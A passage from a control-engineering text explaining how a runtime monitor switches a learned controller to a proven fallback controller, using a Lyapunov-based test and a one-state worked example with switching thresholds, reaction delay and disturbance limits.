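V_b(f(x, π(x))) + Lw̄ ≤ c

where L bounds the slope of V_b. If the test fails, the fallback acts instead.

The state never leaves S_b. If the test passes, the next state is in S_b even under the worst allowed disturbance. If it fails, the fallback keeps the state in S_b because the region is robustly invariant. This guarantee holds for any learned controller, including a network of any size with no bound on its error, but it requires an accurate model or a w̄ large enough to include the model's error.

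Staying in S_b does not ensure convergence, since the learned controller could keep driving the state back to the boundary. The monitor should therefore return control only well inside the region, at a lower level of V_b from which the learned controller has its own guarantee. The gap between the two levels also prevents rapid switching, which can make a system diverge even if each controller would stabilize it alone. One way to rule out such divergence is to find a single Lyapunov function that decreases under both controllers.

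The fallback must have a larger proven region than the learned controller, and a simpler controller does not always have one. In the one-state example, LQR recovers from fewer states than controller B, so switching from B to LQR would be worse than keeping B.

Controller A is a better fallback for B. Suppose again that the input cannot exceed 5 in size, and that A applies the limit whenever its formula gives a larger input. A then recovers every state up to 1.71, and no controller can recover states beyond that.

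A monitor takes time to react, and the learned controller stays active until it does. Suppose the delay is 0.02 time units and the largest kick is 0.5. Under B, a state at 1.62 moves to about 1.69 during the delay, which is still recoverable. The monitor must therefore switch to A once |x| reaches 1.12, so that no kick can take the state beyond 1.62 while B is active. It could return control to B once |x| falls to 0.9. Switching between these two levels cannot prevent convergence, because x² decreases under both controllers for |x| below 1.53.

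The switch fails if the disturbance is larger or the reaction slower than the engineer assumed. After the kick from 0.9 to 1.6 discussed earlier, the monitor has only about 0.03 time units to switch before B makes the state unrecoverable. After a kick from 0.9 to 1.75, the state cannot be recovered even if the monitor switches instantly.

Closely spaced gusts are also dangerous. At 1.69, A's inward push barely exceeds the cubic term, and A needs about half a time unit to bring the state back to 1.12. Early in that recovery, a second kick of 0.02 would push the state beyond the region from which A can recover it. A persistent disturbance shrinks that region. For example, a constant outward push of 1 moves its edge from 1.71 to 1.59. An engineer who expects repeated gusts or steady wind must therefore switch earlier, which leaves the learned controller a smaller operating region.
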